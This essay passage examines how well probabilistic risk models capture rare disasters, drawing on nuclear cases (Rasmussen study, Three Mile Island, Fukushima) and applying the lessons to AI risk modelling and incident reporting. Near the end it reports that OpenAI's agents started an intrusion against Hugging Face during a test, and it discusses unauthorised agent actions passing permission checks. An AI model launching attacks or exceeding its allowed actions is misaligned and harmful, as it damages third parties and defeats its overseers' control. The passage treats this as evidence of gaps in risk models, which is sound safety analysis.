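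Part of the extra uncertainty arose because Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that made a certain kind of core melt ten times less likely, but many of the 98 had no such device.

Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" to include every accident sequence. They thought analysts should instead show that the omitted sequences contribute little to the total risk, and they counted an omission as significant if it would at least double that risk. Nobody had found such a sequence in the three years since the study, though some of the reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up.

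One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. By the 3/n rule, 500 reactor-years without a core melt would support a claim that the chance of one was less than about one in 170 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was one in 20,000, and only the model supported the lower figure.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, and it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which many people had used to argue that reactors were safe. But it allowed its staff to use the estimates to compare designs, and it supported wider use of PRA.

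The nuclear industry's reviewers were more confident about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error range too narrow by a factor of 13, so even a favourable review agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

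### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Ten weeks after the NRC's policy statement, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened as intended and then failed to close. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, the instruments did not show that the valve was still open. Cooling water drained away, the operators could not work out what was wrong, and the core was severely damaged.

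The model had included this kind of accident and identified the right weakness, but the people who could have used the model had not done enough. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities in research and regulation did not reflect the study's findings on small losses of coolant, disturbances in normal operation and human error.

The accident is much weaker evidence about the total rate of core melts. If reactors had run for a combined 500 years by then, the chance of a core melt would have been about 2.5 per cent at the study's estimated rate, and about 12 per cent at five times that rate, the top of the study's error range. One accident therefore suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't refute it. The estimate was also for a complete meltdown, whereas this core melted only partly.

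At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, the list did not include the accident that happened. The National Academies report that the plant's owner, TEPCO, had estimated core damage at about once in a million reactor-years at full power. At that rate, six reactors running for 40 years would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of damage to at least one core. Three cores were badly damaged in March 2011 after an earthquake and a tsunami.

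TEPCO's analysts had considered only events that start inside the plant. They had included the loss of electrical power, but they assessed each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring one could supply electricity. This worked for reactor 5, which received power from a generator at reactor 6. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 got no power this way because the tsunami had struck their neighbours too. Japanese engineers had published guidelines for earthquake PRAs in 2006 but had none for tsunamis.

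The one-in-a-million estimate may have been fair for the events that TEPCO's analysts included, but anyone who read it as the overall risk of core damage would have been badly misled.

### Predicted and recorded losses

Severe accidents are so rare that a single one can change the judgment of PRA. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared PRA's predictions with the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years that the world's plants had accumulated. They used the highest frequencies that analysts commonly calculate, one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release per 100,000. The last column of the table shows how likely the record would be if those frequencies were right and accidents were independent, with Fukushima counted as one event.

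| | Expected | Recorded | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 to 1.5 | 3 | 8 to 19% |
| Large release | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 | 0.5 to 1% |
| Large release, leaving out Chernobyl | 0.1 to 0.15 | 1 | 10 to 14% |

The record of large releases seems to count strongly against the predictions only if it includes Chernobyl. One reason to exclude Chernobyl is that the predictions were for reactors cooled and moderated by ordinary water, and its reactor was a different type. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

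To get more data, they turned to smaller events. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled a database of 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The losses followed a power law:

P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ, with μ ≈ 0.7

With this exponent, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. The curve from the PRAs falls much faster above $1 billion. Sornette and colleagues conclude that it underestimates the frequency of losses that large by a factor of about 100.

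They also found that events fell from 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to slightly more than two a year after Chernobyl, but the proportion of large losses to small ones did not change significantly. They infer that the industry had become better at preventing incidents, but not at stopping them from getting worse.

The factor of 100 doesn't measure the error in a modern plant's PRA. Sovacool relied on archives and press reports, and his database mixes power reactors with other nuclear facilities. The predicted curve dates from the 1970s, although later studies broadly confirmed it. Sornette and colleagues say the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. They suggest power companies compare their PRAs with their own records of losses, which would be a fairer test.

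Their possible explanation for the gap applies to any analysis in stages. They assume that an incident passes from each level of severity to the next with probability β, and that each step adds Λ times as much damage as the step before. If Λ is greater than 1, large losses follow a power law with the exponent:

μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

The predicted curve fits β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, and the recorded losses fit β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10. Each parameter differs by only about 5 per cent, but the exponent drops from about 2.2 to 0.5. A loss ten times as large is then between three and four times as rare, instead of about 145 times. This calculation shows how a small error, repeated at every level, can produce a very large error in the predicted frequency of the worst outcomes. It doesn't prove why the predictions were too low, because its levels are abstract steps and not actual barriers.

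### What plants gained from incomplete models

PRA's defenders reply that its main purpose is to find weak points. The NRC gives it a major role in regulation but combines it with engineering judgement. Even Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that PRA has helped engineers build better safety barriers. They add that people in the field have long treated it as a basis for technical discussion, not as a statement of the true risk.

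According to the National Academies, American plants use PRAs to judge proposed changes, plan maintenance, train operators and choose which equipment to monitor. The NRC has built its own risk model of each plant. Its staff compare that model with the operator's, then revise their own or record the disagreement. This can expose a wrong number or a missing connection, but both models may still omit the same event. In 2014, only a few American plants had PRAs that included floods from outside the plant.

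The defenders are right that a weak point is worth fixing even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten, but that does not justify using the total to show that a plant meets a limit such as INSAG's one in 10,000. A PRA that left out tsunamis also could not have exposed Fukushima's weakness to them. Incidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but plants also changed their equipment, training and management in that period, so it is hard to say how much PRA has reduced accidents.

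### Comparing ways to find hazards

Leveson's theory implies that STPA will find dangers that FMEA and fault trees miss. This can be tested by applying all three methods to the same system, but a fair test is difficult to arrange. The teams need similar skill, time and documents, and no team should see another's results. Otherwise, any difference in the dangers they list may be due to the people rather than the methods.

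The results are also hard to count, because one team may record "the monitor acts too late" as a single finding while another lists ten situations in which it does. Someone who doesn't know which method produced each finding should merge the duplicates and decide which findings could cause harm.

The evidence for STPA described earlier falls short of this. Mylius did not try a rival method, and the trial at Google can't show that engineers who spent five months on an FMEA would have missed the same defects.

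Two separate analyses can also give an idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a later catch. Suppose one team at the invented company uses STPA and finds 24 real dangers, another uses FMEA and finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The FMEA team found half of the STPA team's dangers. If it also found half of all dangers, the total is:

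N ≈ (24 × 20) / 12 = 40

Together the teams found 32, so about eight would remain. The calculation assumes that a danger found by one team is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both teams are likely to find the obvious dangers and miss the obscure ones, just as the separately written programs failed on the same difficult inputs. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low, so the company should treat eight as a minimum. The teams should also use different methods, since teams with the same method are more likely to miss the same dangers.

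### Why AI risk models are harder to check

A reactor has a limited set of functions, but people can use some AI systems for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance considered such systems. The experts suggested that many current AI risk estimates are in effect lower bounds. Even for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of an attacker's steps, the models cover only part of the risk. For loss of control, there are no past cases to start from, and nobody has an objective test of when a list is long enough. Ziosi and colleagues note that a long published catalogue can give a misleading sense of completeness.

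Adding more detail to a model also adds relationships between parameters that analysts may need to estimate. A model with *n* uncertain parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Analysts who wanted to include such relationships would usually have hardly any data for estimating them. This makes it hard to add detail and also make the estimates firmer, so many participants doubted that more complex models would be more accurate.

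Most of the models also describe one attack against a fixed defence. Real defenders respond during an attack, and both sides change their methods from month to month.

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, as an insurer can with a model of flood risk, because no such catastrophe has happened and the models exist to help prevent one. Records of smaller cyber incidents are a poor substitute. They often lack information on whether the attacker used AI, and different sources give very different figures for the damage. Comparing attacks that use AI with those that don't will also become harder as criminals adopt it for routine work.

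Among several partial checks, the participants suggested having different groups build separate models of the same risk. If the models disagree, analysts can find out which assumption is responsible. If every model ranks one safeguard above another, that may be enough for a decision, even when their total risk estimates are far apart. Weather forecasters also combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. But forecasters learn every day how well each model did, and AI risk analysts have no such record. Agreement between models also doesn't protect against a scenario that every group has left out.

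Another check is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change one input at a time and see how much the result changes. In the invented company, the estimate of lost records depended mostly on the chance that someone notices the repeated deletions, so the company should collect data on that input before refining any other. However, the method can test only inputs already in the model.

Partial validation comes closest to a real test. Researchers can randomly assign novices to attempt a hacking task with or without an AI system, then compare the difference in results with the risk model's prediction for that step. But a trial with volunteers can't show how many people would attack or how much damage they would do, and SaferAI's experts disagreed most about those estimates.

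### What incident records could test now

A model divided into stages also predicts minor events, so analysts can test part of it without waiting for a disaster. The invented company's event tree predicts that about ten unauthorised actions will get past the permission check over ten years. If the company found 25 in its logs instead, it could reject that part of the tree, because a count that high would occur less than once in 10,000 times if the prediction were correct.

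Near misses can also reveal gaps in the list. Suppose the company sorts 40 near misses by cause, and six of the causes appear only once. A rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next near miss will have a cause nobody has recorded:

causes seen once / total near misses = 6/40 = 15%

If this figure stays high from year to year, the list is far from complete. A low figure is only partly reassuring, because the rule measures how common the missing causes are, not how much harm they could do. A cause that leads directly to disaster may never appear among the near misses.

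The Hugging Face intrusion is a simpler check on coverage. SaferAI's cyber models start with a human attacker, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents started the attack themselves during a test. The models could not have predicted this, because SaferAI built them to study misuse. As with TEPCO's estimate, a reader who took the models' result for the whole cyber risk from AI would have missed attacks that start this way.

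One well-documented case can reveal an omission in the model, but analysts need records from many companies to estimate how often failures occur, and the public records are not good enough. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most common or most serious ones. Many AI safeguards are also so new that there is little evidence of how well they work in real use.

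Such records don't always reach the people who need them, as the nuclear industry learned from the accident at Three Mile Island. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a writer recalls his disbelief that staff there had not known about an earlier event at another plant, Davis-Besse, where a relief valve had also stuck open. This is one person's recollection, but it describes the kind of warning that a reporting system should pass on.

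Companies may be reluctant to report their own failures to a regulator. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects the reports instead of the aviation regulator. They wanted a similar system for AI, with legal protection for people who report in good faith. They also suggested publishing general findings but sharing details that could help an attacker only with trusted technical bodies.

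For a staged model, a useful report would include a timeline of what each barrier did, along with the software version and the amount of use. Companies would also have to report when barriers worked. A monitor that missed ten attacks has a failure rate of 10 per cent if it stopped 90 others, but 100 per cent if it stopped none.
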